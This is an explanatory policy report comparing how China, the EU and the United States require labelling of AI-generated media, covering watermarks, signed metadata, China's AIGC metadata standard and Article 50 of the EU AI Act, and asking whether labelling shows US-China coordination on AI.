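# Synthetic media labelling rules in China, the EU and the United States as a test of US-China coordination on AI

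## What is synthetic media labelling, and why treat it as a test of coordination?

Synthetic media are text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes that an AI system has generated or substantially altered. Labelling means marking such content with a sign of its origin, either a notice that people can see or hear or a signal that only software can detect. To make AI-generated content identifiable, China has used binding rules and a mandatory technical standard, the European Union has used Article 50 of its AI Act and a voluntary code, and the United States has used company pledges, an industry standard and state laws. China and the United States are rivals in AI, but several analysts have proposed labelling as an area where they could work together. Whether they did so bears on whether they could coordinate on AI risks more dangerous than fake media.

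### Four tools and one photograph

Suppose someone asks an image generator for a ferry burning in a harbour and gets a convincing picture of a fire that never happened. The picture goes onto a social media site, strangers copy it, and the next day it reaches an editor in another country. Four tools might help her work out what it is.

A visible label is a notice on the picture itself, such as the words "AI-generated" in a corner. Viewers need no software to read it, but anyone can crop it off or paste the same words onto a genuine photograph. In the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) therefore see visible marks as useful for setting norms of disclosure among honest users but as weak protection against dishonest ones.

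Metadata is descriptive data stored in the file alongside the picture, such as the name of the generator and the date. Anyone who can open the file can rewrite plain metadata, but signed metadata is harder to falsify. The company that runs the generator uses a secret key to compute a signature over the picture and its metadata together. The editor's software then uses a matching public key to check that the key's holder signed them and that nothing has changed since. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body, has defined a widely used form of signed metadata called Content Credentials. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), from the US government's standards institute, NIST, compares the signature to a notary's stamp. The signature shows that the signer vouched for the metadata, but not that the metadata is true, so a reader's confidence in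 it depends on how far they trust the signer.

Metadata, whether plain or signed, is stored alongside the pixels and can be separated from them. A screenshot of the ferry image copies the picture but not the metadata. Uploading, resizing or converting the file can also remove the metadata, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

A watermark avoids this problem by putting the signal into the picture itself. Software changes the pixels in a pattern too faint for people to notice, and a matching detector looks for the pattern later. Google puts its SynthID watermark on all the images its AI generates, as *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes, and OpenAI began adding SynthID to its own images in May 2026. A watermark may survive a screenshot that would remove the metadata, but it may also carry much less information. In some schemes,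 a detector can tell only whether the watermark is present.

A signature check also gives a definite match or mismatch, whereas a watermark detector gives a probability. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) explains that the detector returns a p-value, roughly the probability that content made without the watermark would resemble marked content this closely. Somebody has to choose a threshold, and any threshold produces some false positives and false negatives. Attackers can cause more errors by removing or forging watermarks. NIST describes experiments in which researchers trained an AI system to remove a watermark from images without knowing how the watermark worked, and others in which they forged one. Text is harder to mark than images because it has fewer places to hide a signal and is easy to reword. In passages of about 225 words, repeated automatic paraphrasing could cut the detection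 rate to 20%.

The last tool, after-the-fact detection, works without the cooperation of whoever made the picture. A trained model examines the ferry picture for traces of AI generation. Young and colleagues speculate that Microsoft's detectors could reach about 95% accuracy on images from known generators when nobody is trying to fool them.

Images already circulating online are harder to detect. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 detectors and general AI models on 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had spread online and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. The ten conventional image detectors caught on average 28% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 12% of the genuine ones. General-purpose models that accept images did better, catching 52% and wrongly flagging 6%. The best of them, Gemini-3.8-Flash, caught 60% and wrongly flagged under 2%. One specialist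 model caught two thirds of the AI images but also flagged half the genuine photographs. For 37% of the AI images, at least three quarters of the detectors classified the image as real. The collection favours cases that a reporter or fact-checker had managed to document, so these rates may not hold for AI images in general. The collection also shows that a small edit can make a photograph misleading. In one case, somebody used AI to erase two parked vehicles from a photograph, then submitted it as proof that a fire hazard was gone.

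Even with a perfect detector, the editor would learn that the ferry is synthetic but not who made it. *SynthID-Image* distinguishes detecting AI content from recording its provenance, meaning where it came from and how it was changed.

If she finds no mark, she has learned almost nothing about whether the picture of the ferry is real or generated. OpenAI runs a checking service that returns "not_detected" when it finds none of the company's signals, and *Content provenance*, OpenAI's guide for developers, lists possible reasons for that result. Someone may have stripped the metadata, compression may have degraded the watermark, or the picture may come from an older model or another company's model. People who run a generator on their own computers can often turn off the watermark by editing the code.

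The presence of a mark can also mislead. Young and colleagues describe an attack in which someone uses an AI system to make a near-identical copy of a genuine photograph, then cites the copy's correct "AI-generated" result to discredit the original.

### Why the receiving side has to be able to read the label

The editor was in another country, as is usually the case. Qian (2026) gives a Chinese example in *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*. ByteDance, a Chinese technology company, offers a video generator called Seedance 2.0 to users abroad, and its output has no watermark by default. People in China can use the service through a VPN and post the results on the Chinese internet. This gap would remain even if every provider inside China complied perfectly, and Qian concludes that closing it would probably require international coordination on provenance standards.

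A label helps only if the recipient can read it. If the company behind the ferry picture wrote its metadata exactly as Chinese rules prescribe, the editor's software would not detect the label if it checked only for Content Credentials. This already happens between companies in one country. OpenAI's checker, for example, returns "not_detected" for an image whose valid credentials come from a different issuer. Watermarks make the problem worse because many need their own detector. NIST points out that if every developer uses a private scheme, users have to consult a separate service for each. Publishing the detectors would solve that problem, but it would also let an attacker test doctored images against them until one passed.

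Dong (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, gives a diplomatic reason to care about labelling in *Beyond Accusation*. When trust is low, officials in one country may conclude within hours that an unverified video is an operation by the other's government, long before forensic experts can report. Dong proposes, among other measures, making the two countries' technical standards interoperable, so that a source label on an image generated in one country stays readable in the other.

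### The case for an early test, and the first objection

The case for treating labelling as an early test of US-China coordination starts from shared aims. Chinese and EU law both require marks on AI-generated content. US federal guidance and company commitments also supported marking, although the guidance reflects the Biden administration's aims in 2023 and 2024, which may not have lasted. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, published shortly after Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to open talks on AI, noted that both governments were concerned with how to label AI output. It argued that solutions would have limited impact "if adopted one country at a time", and suggested that expert teams from both sides explore how to make their systems as compatible as possible. It also said early wins were essential to showing both sides that the talks were worthwhile.

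Labelling also gives away little of military value. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examine why rivals hold back from joint work, including the risk that it may strengthen the other side's AI or expose sensitive information. They note that in the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Bucknall and colleagues judge that shared protocols and verification methods may suit cooperation between rivals today. Their subject is safety research, but it is reasonable to infer that the point also applies to label formats, because telling a foreign engineer where to find a metadata entry reveals nothing about how to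 build the model that wrote it. Watermark keys are a partial exception because they are worth guarding, though more for commercial and security reasons than military ones.

Reading someone else's intact metadata is also a modest engineering task, much smaller than making a label that survives a determined attacker. The latter is unsolved, and Young and colleagues say that no foolproof method exists. Supporting a published metadata format takes only ordinary programming, and C2PA's specification is free to download and comes with open-source tools. The harder part is getting many companies to adopt a common framework and use it consistently, which NIST expects to be difficult even without a geopolitical rivalry.

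The argument is that if the United States and China cannot make their labels compatible, even though their aims overlap and little is at risk, we should expect less coordination on AI issues that involve more secrecy and higher stakes.

Calling labelling a test of coordination is an analyst's interpretation, since neither government announced a trial, set a deadline or said what would count as passing. If the two countries' systems turn out to be unconnected, the two sides may have tried to connect them and failed, or nobody with authority may have thought it worth the effort. These explanations have quite different implications for other AI risks. Dong observes that the US-China agenda has grown to include military AI, frontier models, biosecurity and cybersecurity while disinformation has barely entered it, which gives the second explanation some weight. Because the stakes are low, labelling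 is easy to agree on but also easy to neglect. Treating it as a test is only as sound as the evidence about who attempted what.

### What would count as coordination

"Coordination" is a loose word here. Bucknall and colleagues use it for parties that acknowledge shared views or agree to pursue common goals separately and in parallel. They reserve "collaboration" for joint work, use "cooperation" to cover both, and note that scholars have not settled on any of these usages. By their definition a joint statement of good intentions already qualifies. Asking what happened to labelling takes a finer scale, with five levels:

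1. **Similar aims.** Both governments say they want people to be able to identify AI-generated media.
2. **Similar rules.** Both impose comparable duties, for instance that the company behind the ferry picture must put a machine-readable mark in the file.
3. **Technical interoperability.** Software on one side can read the other side's mark and act on it, so that the editor's tool recognises the foreign label.
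4. **Mutual recognition.** A label that satisfies one country's law also counts under the other's, and the company need not label the ferry twice.
5. **A negotiated commitment.** The governments have agreed with each other to do something about labelling and can hold each other to it.

Each step usually involves more commitment than the one before, but the steps don't have to happen in sequence. Companies can build interoperable tools without government involvement, and two presidents could sign a pledge on labelling while each country's software still couldn't read the other's labels.

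Similar aims and similar rules are poor evidence of coordination because they can appear without any contact. Two governments facing the same image generators and the same frauds may well write similar laws, and one may copy the other without asking. In coordination, one side acts because of what the other did or promised, which leaves evidence such as a consultation, a clause that changed after it, or a published mapping between two metadata formats. Even interoperability needs to be checked for such evidence, since a single company selling in both markets may support both formats for its own convenience. Mutual recognition and negotiated commitments, however, cannot come about by accident.

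The EU belongs in the comparison because comparing only the US and China cannot separate the effects of rivalry from ordinary regulatory friction. If American and European labels work together but American and Chinese labels do not, rivalry becomes a plausible explanation. If no pair works together, the cause is probably more mundane, such as incompatible formats or a lack of commercial interest. This evidence would be limited, since three regimes are a small sample and differ in more than their alliances. The EU also matters because the AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell there, and it calls for marking that is "effective, interoperable, robust, and reliable", as quoted by the Center for Data Innovation (2024). American and Chinese companies could therefore meet the same European requirement without their governments talking to each other. OpenAI, for example, announced in October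 2026 that it was extending its provenance work to text in the EU to comply with the Act.

### A short chronology

Chinese regulators issued rules in 2019, in force from January 2020, that required prominent labels on audio and video made with deep learning or virtual reality. A second set, in force from 10 January 2023, extended labelling to text, images and virtual scenes, according to Qian. During 2023 major American companies made voluntary commitments on transparency, and in November Biden and Xi agreed to open a dialogue on AI. The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. China's current Labelling Measures took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025. The EU's voluntary code of practice on labelling followed on 10 June 2026, and amendments to the AI Act entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays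 key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Article 50(2) of the Act, which requires AI output to be marked in machine-readable form, began to apply to new systems on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

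## What do China's rules require?

A company that offers an AI generator to the public in mainland China must add a visible label wherever the output might mislead people and write a metadata entry called the AIGC ("AI-generated content") field into every file. Online platforms must then check uploads for that field and show viewers a notice beside any content that carries it. The Labelling Measures and the mandatory standard GB 45438-2025 set out these duties in detail, many of which grew out of rules that regulators had been issuing since 2019.

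### How the rules built up

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued the *Provisions on the Administration of Network Audio-Video Information Services* (2019) with the culture ministry and the broadcasting regulator. The provisions required both platforms and users to prominently label audio and video made with deep learning or virtual reality, but did not define "prominently". Platforms also had to install technology to detect such material. If they found any without a label, they had to stop transmitting it immediately and could resume only after adding one.

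In 2021, regulators issued rules on recommendation algorithms that extended the platforms' duty beyond audio and video. Article 9 requires a service that finds any unmarked synthetic information to mark it before letting it spread further (*Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, 2022, as published by AGORA, an online archive of AI laws). The rules also added a fine for services that fail to do so.

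The split between two kinds of label dates from the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022). "Deep synthesis" was the regulators' term for making synthetic media with deep learning and similar methods. Article 16 requires providers to attach a technical mark that does not interfere with use, and to keep logs. Article 17 requires a conspicuous label where a service might confuse or mislead the public, and it lists chatbots that imitate people, cloned voices, face swaps and realistic immersive scenes. Other services need only offer a labelling function and tell users about it. Article 18 forbids anyone to use technical means to delete, alter or conceal either label. But the provisions did not specify a format for the Article 16 mark, so platforms had no common mark to detect.

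The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) added little on labelling. Article 12 requires providers to label images, video and other output under the deep synthesis rules. The measures define a provider as anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface. They exclude laboratories and companies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies take "technical measures" against it.

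Regulators were already working on the missing detail. In August 2023 a standards committee circulated a draft guide under which visible text would fill at least 0.3% of the screen or be at least 20 pixels high, according to Akin Gump's *Technical Committee Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standards* (2023). The CAC published draft labelling rules in September 2024. It issued the final rules on 14 March 2025, jointly with the ministries for industry and public security and the broadcasting regulator. These *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) specify what the metadata must contain and require platforms to sort uploads into three classes, app stores to check labelling materials, and users to declare AI content of every type.

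The accompanying standard sets the format of the labels. Trivium China's *CAC finalizes AI labeling rules* (2025) says that Chinese regulators rarely release a regulation and a matching standard together. The standard is binding, so its number begins with "GB" rather than the "GB/T" used for recommended standards. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* says that mandatory standards have almost as much authority as law, and that compliance staff may find them more useful than the legal text. The older rules also remain in force.

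### Who has to do what

Suppose the picture of the burning ferry came from a Chinese app built on another company's model. Chinese rules call that company a "technical supporter". Under the deep synthesis provisions, it must manage its training data, review its algorithms and cooperate with inspections. If its tools can edit faces or voices, it must also carry out a security assessment and prompt users to get consent from the person whose likeness they are editing.

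Articles 16 and 17 place the labelling duties on service providers and do not mention technical supporters. This omission exempts fewer companies than it appears to, because GB 45438-2025 counts a company that serves the public through a programming interface as a service provider. A company can also be both a service provider and a technical supporter. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* gives the example of DeepSeek, which supplies models for other companies' products and also runs its own chatbot.

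The company behind the app has the most duties. It must write the AIGC field into the picture's metadata and, if the picture might mislead people, add a visible label. When the user downloads or exports the picture, the visible label must be in the saved file, not only on the app's screen. The company must also explain its labels in the user agreement and give regulators its labelling materials when it registers its algorithm or undergoes a security assessment.

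The rules do not define what might confuse the public, so it is less clear how often the visible label is compulsory. An annex to the standard lists typical cases, including text-to-image tools, video generators and music services. The list covers most of what consumers use, but the annex is not binding.

Before listing an app, app stores ask whether it offers generative AI and, if so, examine its labelling materials. Users who post AI-generated content must declare it as such and apply the platform's labelling tool. This duty matters most for people who run a generator on their own computer, because no service provider handles the content before it reaches the platform.

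Article 10 of the Labelling Measures also forbids anyone to "maliciously" delete, alter, forge or conceal a label, or to supply tools for doing so. The 2022 ban did not mention forgery or tools, and it did not require malice. The Measures do not define malice, but requiring it might protect someone whose editing software strips the metadata by accident.

### How a platform classifies an upload

When a user posts the ferry picture on a social media platform, the platform first checks the picture's metadata. Its next step depends on the metadata, what the user has declared and what its own detection tools find.

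| What the platform finds | What it must tell viewers | Matching Label value |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata stating that the content is AI-generated | The content is AI-generated (confirmed) | 1 |
| No such metadata, but the user declares AI content | The content may be AI-generated (possible) | 2 |
| No such metadata or declaration, but a visible label or other traces of AI generation | The content is suspected of being AI-generated (suspected) | 3 |

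The Label values in the standard's AIGC field correspond to the same three degrees of certainty. In all three cases the platform also writes its own name or code and a content number into the file's metadata, so a picture uploaded without an AIGC field can gain one.

The ranking places metadata above a user's declaration. If a file's metadata is intact, the platform adds a notice that the picture is AI-generated. If a user truthfully declares the ferry picture but the metadata is missing, the notice is only that it "may" be AI-generated. A picture with "AI-generated" printed in the corner but no metadata or declaration is only "suspected". That caution makes sense because the printed words are easy to fake, but the rules treat unsigned metadata as conclusive even though it is easy to fake too.

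The "suspected" class depends on how well the platform can detect AI content, and GB 45438-2025 sets no minimum accuracy for detection. A platform could meet every rule about the size and wording of notices and still miss much of the unlabelled AI content.

### The exception for output without a visible label

Article 9 of the Labelling Measures lets a user, such as an advertising agency making a poster, ask a provider for AI-generated content without a visible label. The provider may agree if its user agreement makes clear that the user is responsible for labelling the content and for how it is used. The provider must then keep logs, including information about who received the content, for at least six months.

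The exception covers only the visible label. The provider must still write the AIGC field into the file's metadata, so a platform can recognise the file later unless someone strips the metadata. According to the CAC's answers to reporters, reproduced in Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*, users must also declare the content and add a visible label before publishing it. The agency can therefore work on an unlabelled image but cannot publish it that way. The CAC presented the exception as a response to the needs of industry and society.

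### What a visible label must look like

The details are in GB 45438-2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025). A written label must contain "AI" or the Chinese for "artificial intelligence", plus a word for "generated" or "synthesised". Text output may instead carry a small superscript-style mark containing "AI".

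On an image, the label goes along an edge or in a corner, and its characters must be at least 5% as tall as the image's shortest side. If the ferry picture measures 1,500 by 1,000 pixels, the characters must be at least 50 pixels high. The 5% rule also applies to video. The label must appear in the opening frames and stay for at least two seconds at normal playback speed, but labels later in the video are optional. Someone who joins a long clip halfway through or sees an excerpt may therefore see no label in the video itself and have to rely on the platform's notice.

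Audio must include either a spoken notice at normal speed or the rhythm short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI". The notice or rhythm can come at the beginning, at the end or at a suitable point in between. For a voice assistant, "beginning" and "end" refer to each exchange, not the whole conversation. A chatbot can display a notice continuously near its answers or elsewhere on the screen.

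The CAC described the text symbols, the audio rhythm and the metadata entries as low-cost ways to comply. The Labelling Measures encourage watermarks and the standard permits them, but neither requires them. According to the CAC, watermarking multimedia files and hiding marks in text remain technically difficult or might raise companies' costs. The compulsory machine-readable mark is therefore the metadata, which a screenshot does not preserve.

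### What the AIGC field contains

The standard prescribes a format with seven entries. If an invented provider called ExampleAI had just generated the ferry picture, the field might look like this, with line breaks added:

```json
{"AIGC": {
  "Label": "1",
  "ContentProducer": "ExampleAI",
  "ProduceID": "FERRY-0001",
  "ReservedCode1": "",
  "ContentPropagator": "ExampleAI",
  "PropagateID": "FERRY-0001",
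  "ReservedCode2": ""
}}
```

- **Label** gives the content's status: 1 for AI-generated, 2 for possibly AI-generated and 3 for suspected.
- **ContentProducer** holds the name or code of the service provider that generated the content.
- **ProduceID** is the provider's unique number for that piece of content.
- **ReservedCode1** is a space where the provider may store security information, such as a digital signature, to protect the content and the label.
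- **ContentPropagator** holds the name or code of the platform that distributes the content.
- **PropagateID** is the platform's unique number for the content.
- **ReservedCode2** gives the platform the same optional space for security information.

No platform has handled the ferry picture when the app creates it, so the provider enters its own name and number in the platform's entries as well. A file may contain only one AIGC label, and the label has space for only one platform, so it has no obvious way to record a chain of reposts. It also has no dedicated entry for the date, the model or later edits.

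The values must consist mainly of basic single-byte characters, so a company name written in Chinese is a poor fit. Regulators published a separate guide to codes for service providers at the same time as the standard.

Because the two security entries are optional, a provider can comply with plain, unsigned metadata. A forger could then copy a real company's code into a fake file or change the content's ID number. The standard gives an example of protection, a short code computed from the metadata and stored in ReservedCode1, but leaves each company to arrange its own security.

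### The August 2025 practice guides

On 28 August 2025, four days before the rules took effect, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, adopted more detailed, non-binding guidance. MLex's *China's issues guidelines on labeling, detecting AI-generated content* (2025) lists six guides. Four explain how to write metadata into text, image, audio and video files, one covers metadata security, and one gives a framework for detecting AI content.

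The image guide, which Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Image Content* summarises, specifies where to put the AIGC field in JPEG, PNG, GIF, TIFF, WebP and HEIF files, and includes sample Python code. It uses XMP, a standard for storing metadata in many kinds of file, and gives TC260's entries their own namespace, an identifier that distinguishes them from other metadata. The guide also allows alternatives, such as a comment field in the EXIF data that cameras commonly write, so software that checks only the XMP data could miss some labels that follow the guide.

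The security guide covers details that the standard left open. According to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Cybersecurity Protection for AI-Generated Synthetic Content Identification Metadata*, it describes digital signatures for checking who wrote the metadata, and hashes and content fingerprints for tying the metadata to the content. A hash is a short code computed from the file's data that changes if the data change. A fingerprint is computed from features of the content and can tolerate small alterations. With either method, a checker could notice if somebody had moved the AIGC field from the ferry picture to an unrelated photograph. The guide's SecurityData format can hold some information that anyone can verify and some that the public cannot, so an outside editor could use only the first kind.

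*Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* calls the official guidance on detecting AI content notably vague. Platforms therefore have precise instructions for reading labels but little help identifying AI content that has no label.

### Legal basis and penalties

The Labelling Measures set no fines, and the CAC describes them as a normative document that refines earlier regulations. Article 13 directs the internet, telecommunications, police and broadcasting authorities to handle violations under existing laws, so the penalty for a missing label depends on which law they apply.

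The algorithm provisions offer the most direct route to penalties. If a platform fails to mark synthetic content it has discovered, and no higher law covers the case, regulators can issue a warning and order it to correct the fault. If it refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend updates to its service and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (at most about $14,300). The generative AI measures refer to the Cybersecurity Law and other statutes for penalties. Where those statutes don't cover the case, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend the service. The deep synthesis provisions also allow police sanctions and criminal prosecution where the conduct breaks other laws.

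China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), a new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, improving AI ethics rules and monitoring risks more closely.

The larger change for platforms concerns illegal information. Greenberg Traurig's *China's Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* explains that authorities can now fine a company between 50,000 and 500,000 yuan for failing to stop its spread, even if it has not defied an earlier order. The maximum rises to 2 million yuan in aggravated cases and to 10 million yuan (about $1.43 million) if the consequences are particularly serious. Authorities can fine the person responsible up to 1 million yuan.

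These fines do not automatically apply to unlabelled content, because a harmless AI picture without a label is not obviously "illegal information". A fabricated report of a ferry disaster might be, so the threat of a large fine is more credible when the unlabelled content is also false and damaging.

The amended law also applies to any conduct abroad that endangers China's cybersecurity, whereas the old text covered only harm to critical infrastructure. It probably would not cover a foreign company that merely omits the AIGC field. Greenberg Traurig knew of no announced investigations or penalties against companies outside China.

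Later in 2026, regulators added a labelling rule for micro-dramas, which are series of very short episodes. From 1 September, producers who use AI to make them must put a notice in a conspicuous place in every episode, according to the Hong Kong China News Agency (2026). On 7 September, the Supreme People's Court issued guidelines on civil disputes and other cases involving AI. Creating or distributing a recognisable digital copy of someone's face or voice without consent infringes that person's rights, according to Global Times' *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026). Because liability in such a case depends on consent, labelling the copy as AI-generated would not by itself make it lawful.

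### What the labels are for

The official case for labelling is that people need help telling AI-generated content from real content. Article 17 of the deep synthesis provisions refers to confusing or misleading the public, and Article 7 requires providers to have systems against telecommunications fraud. The CAC says the Labelling Measures should help users recognise false information and show what is AI-generated, who generated it and where it came from.

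Geopolitechs describes several incidents from the months before the Measures appeared. In October 2024, videos imitating the voice of Lei Jun, head of the electronics company Xiaomi, drew more than 120 million views. After an earthquake in Tibet in January 2025, an AI-generated picture of a child trapped under rubble spread widely. In March 2025, a man used an AI writing tool to invent a story that a celebrity had gambled away a fortune in Macau. Four days later, police announced that they had identified him and that he had received eight days' detention. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that a 2026 campaign also targeted false information and impersonation, as well as vulgar content and harm to minors.

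Outside analysts at Trivium China see a further purpose. They argue that regulators fear AI output will break censorship rules, and are therefore connecting it to the country's wider system for tracing and controlling content. Official texts support the point about tracing. The CAC's announcement, reprinted on zgm.cn, says that labels are for "supervision and tracing" as well as for reminding users. Li Qiangzhi (2025), a researcher at the state-run China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, writes that labels help trace those responsible for violations.

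The earlier rules also have explicit political aims. In its *Answers to Reporters on the Audio-Video Provisions* (2019), the CAC warned that deepfakes could threaten political security and social stability. The deep synthesis provisions require services to keep to the "correct political direction". China Daily (2024) listed protecting national security as one aim of the draft labelling rules, though Article 1 of the final Measures does not mention it.

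Officials could trace a user by joining the label to records that companies already keep. The AIGC field identifies the company and gives the content a number, but does not identify the user. But the deep synthesis provisions require the company to verify its users' real identities, store logs and assist inspectors. If its records connect the content number to an account, officials with access to them could trace the ferry file to the person who requested it. The same method would help them find a fraudster or the maker of a banned political satire. Trivium gives no example of officials using a label this way, so its argument rests on the system's design and the regulators' wider concerns. The Macau case also shows that police could identify an AI-written rumour's author before the Measures took effect.

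Reading the label does not require access to those records. A foreign platform could check whether the Label value is 1 and display a notice without knowing who made the picture or sending anything to Chinese authorities. Li goes further and presents labelling as a way to bridge differences between countries' rules, with China's standards developing into a toolkit that other countries could copy.

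## What does the EU AI Act require?

Article 50 of the AI Act divides labelling duties between the company that offers an AI system and the organisation that publishes its output. The company must put a machine-readable mark in the output. The publisher must tell people when they are looking at a deepfake or reading certain kinds of AI-written text. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply, and non-binding guidelines from the European Commission, the EU's executive, explain who and what the article covers.

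### Marking the output: Article 50(2)

Providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text must mark the output so that software can detect it as artificial. The amended text, on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, also requires the technical solutions they use to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, "as far as this is technically feasible". Providers may take into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The company whose system generated the picture of the burning ferry would have to mark the file, but would not have to print a notice on the picture. It would have to mark the file even if the picture looked like a cartoon, because the duty does not depend on whether the picture might mislead anyone.

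The article exempts tools that only assist with standard editing, tools that do not substantially alter the user's material or its meaning, and systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the Act, the guidelines and the code, collects the guidelines' examples. Correcting spelling, minor cropping and removing red eye need no mark, but summarising a text, cloning a particular person's voice and removing an object from a photograph do. The faked fire-hazard photograph that Yu and colleagues collected would therefore need a mark. Some edits are harder to classify, and Orrick lists conversion between colour and black and white both among the edits that need a mark and among those that do not.

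Some outputs need no mark. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists source code, short strings of characters, output that only machines process, and intermediate material in closed production settings such as film-making. According to the law firm Reed Smith, internal business tools can also be exempt if the output is not meant to leave the organisation, the system runs in a controlled environment, and safeguards exist against foreseeable misuse. Lawyers disagree about translations. Reed Smith says they need no mark, Orrick says they do, and the Commission's list does not mention them.

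### Telling people: Article 50(4) and 50(5)

Article 50(4) requires deployers, meaning those who use an AI system professionally, to disclose that an image, recording or video is artificial if it is a deepfake. The Act defines a deepfake as AI content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Under the Commission's guidelines, "existing" includes anything that could plausibly exist or have existed, so a photorealistic portrait of an invented person can qualify. A picture of a ferry fire that never happened can also qualify if a news site publishes it where readers expect real photographs.

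Whether AI-generated content needs a notice depends on context as much as realism. An AI-generated background in a feature film is unlikely to need one, since audiences do not expect film scenery to be real. Reed Smith reports, however, that AI-generated actors and digital de-aging do need a notice. An advertisement can show a product against an AI-generated background without a notice, but an AI image that makes the product look better than it is counts as a deepfake.

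The disclosure rule is lighter for works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional: the deployer must still disclose the deepfake, but in a way that does not spoil the work. Under the guidelines, this exception is read strictly, so the ordinary rule applies to a piece that both informs and entertains.

The second duty in Article 50(4) covers AI-generated or manipulated text that a deployer publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. AI-written weather warnings on social media need a disclosure, but a novel does not, nor does a news summary that a chatbot shows to one user. The duty also does not apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The review has to address the substance, so running a spellchecker is not enough. A newspaper whose editors check AI-drafted articles can therefore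 publish them without a notice, so a missing label does not tell readers that a human wrote the article.

Under Article 50(5), people must receive the notice clearly and distinguishably, no later than their first exposure to the content, and in a form that meets accessibility law. A deployer cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark alone, because viewers should not need a tool to learn that a picture is a deepfake. A notice that appears only in the terms and conditions or the closing credits is not enough either. The deployer has to repeat the notice where people are likely to join partway through, as with a live broadcast.

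### Foreign companies, fines and dates

The Act applies to a provider outside the EU if it places its system on the EU market or puts it into service there. It also applies if people use the system's output in the EU, which could in principle cover almost any generator in the world. The final guidelines narrow this second condition. According to Reed Smith, incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use in the EU should not by itself trigger Article 50. A Chinese company that sells a video generator to customers in the EU must therefore mark its output, as a French or American company must, but a company whose output reaches the EU only incidentally may not have to.

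Deployers outside the EU may still have to label their deepfakes. Posting a deepfake on the open internet may count as using it in the EU, even if the deployer never aimed it at Europeans. The law firm Reed Smith thinks deployers will find it hard to avoid the labelling duty without blocking access from the EU.

Fines for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026). Authorities can make allowances for smaller companies. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement, but the Commission's AI Office supervises some systems, including those whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model.

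Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force six days earlier, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to comply with the marking duty. Mondaq noted in January that an earlier proposal would have paused that duty until 2 February 2027. Deployers got no extra time. They do not have to label deepfakes generated before 2 August, but the rule covers text published from that date, even if it was drafted earlier.

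Since 2 December the marking duty has covered both old and new systems. *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), published that day by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that Poland's AI enforcement office had been operating since 28 October, the first such national body in the EU to be fully set up. The office can inspect companies, order them to fix or stop using a system, and fine them. The report also corrected a claim in some Chinese media that unmarked content could bring a fine of 7% of turnover. That maximum applies to prohibited practices, which since 2 December have included using AI to make intimate images of people without their consent. The EU was still writing common technical standards for marking and detailed rules for interoperable detection. No fine or case under the marking duty appears to have been made public in its first three days.

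### What the Code asks of providers

For companies that sign it, the Article 50 Code specifies the technical measures that Article 50 leaves open. Six independent experts appointed by the AI Office led the drafting, and more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments took part, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page. The Code has one section for providers and one for deployers, and companies sign only the section that fits their role.

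The Commission judged the Code adequate on 8 July 2026, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, agreed the next day. Authorities will focus on checking whether signatories follow the Code, and may treat adherence as a reason to lower a fine, though it does not conclusively prove that a company has obeyed the law. A company that does not sign must show that its own method is equally adequate and can expect more requests for information. If the Commission had found the Code inadequate, Article 50(7) would have allowed it to impose common rules instead.

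The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) is based on the view that no single marking technique yet meets all four of the Act's requirements for content that can spread online. Signatories must therefore use two. The first is metadata, with a digital signature and a time stamp, that records whether AI generated or manipulated the content. The second is an imperceptible watermark. Both apply to images, audio, video and text inside files such as PDFs. The Code names no metadata format, but IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, considers C2PA's technology the only one that fits the description.

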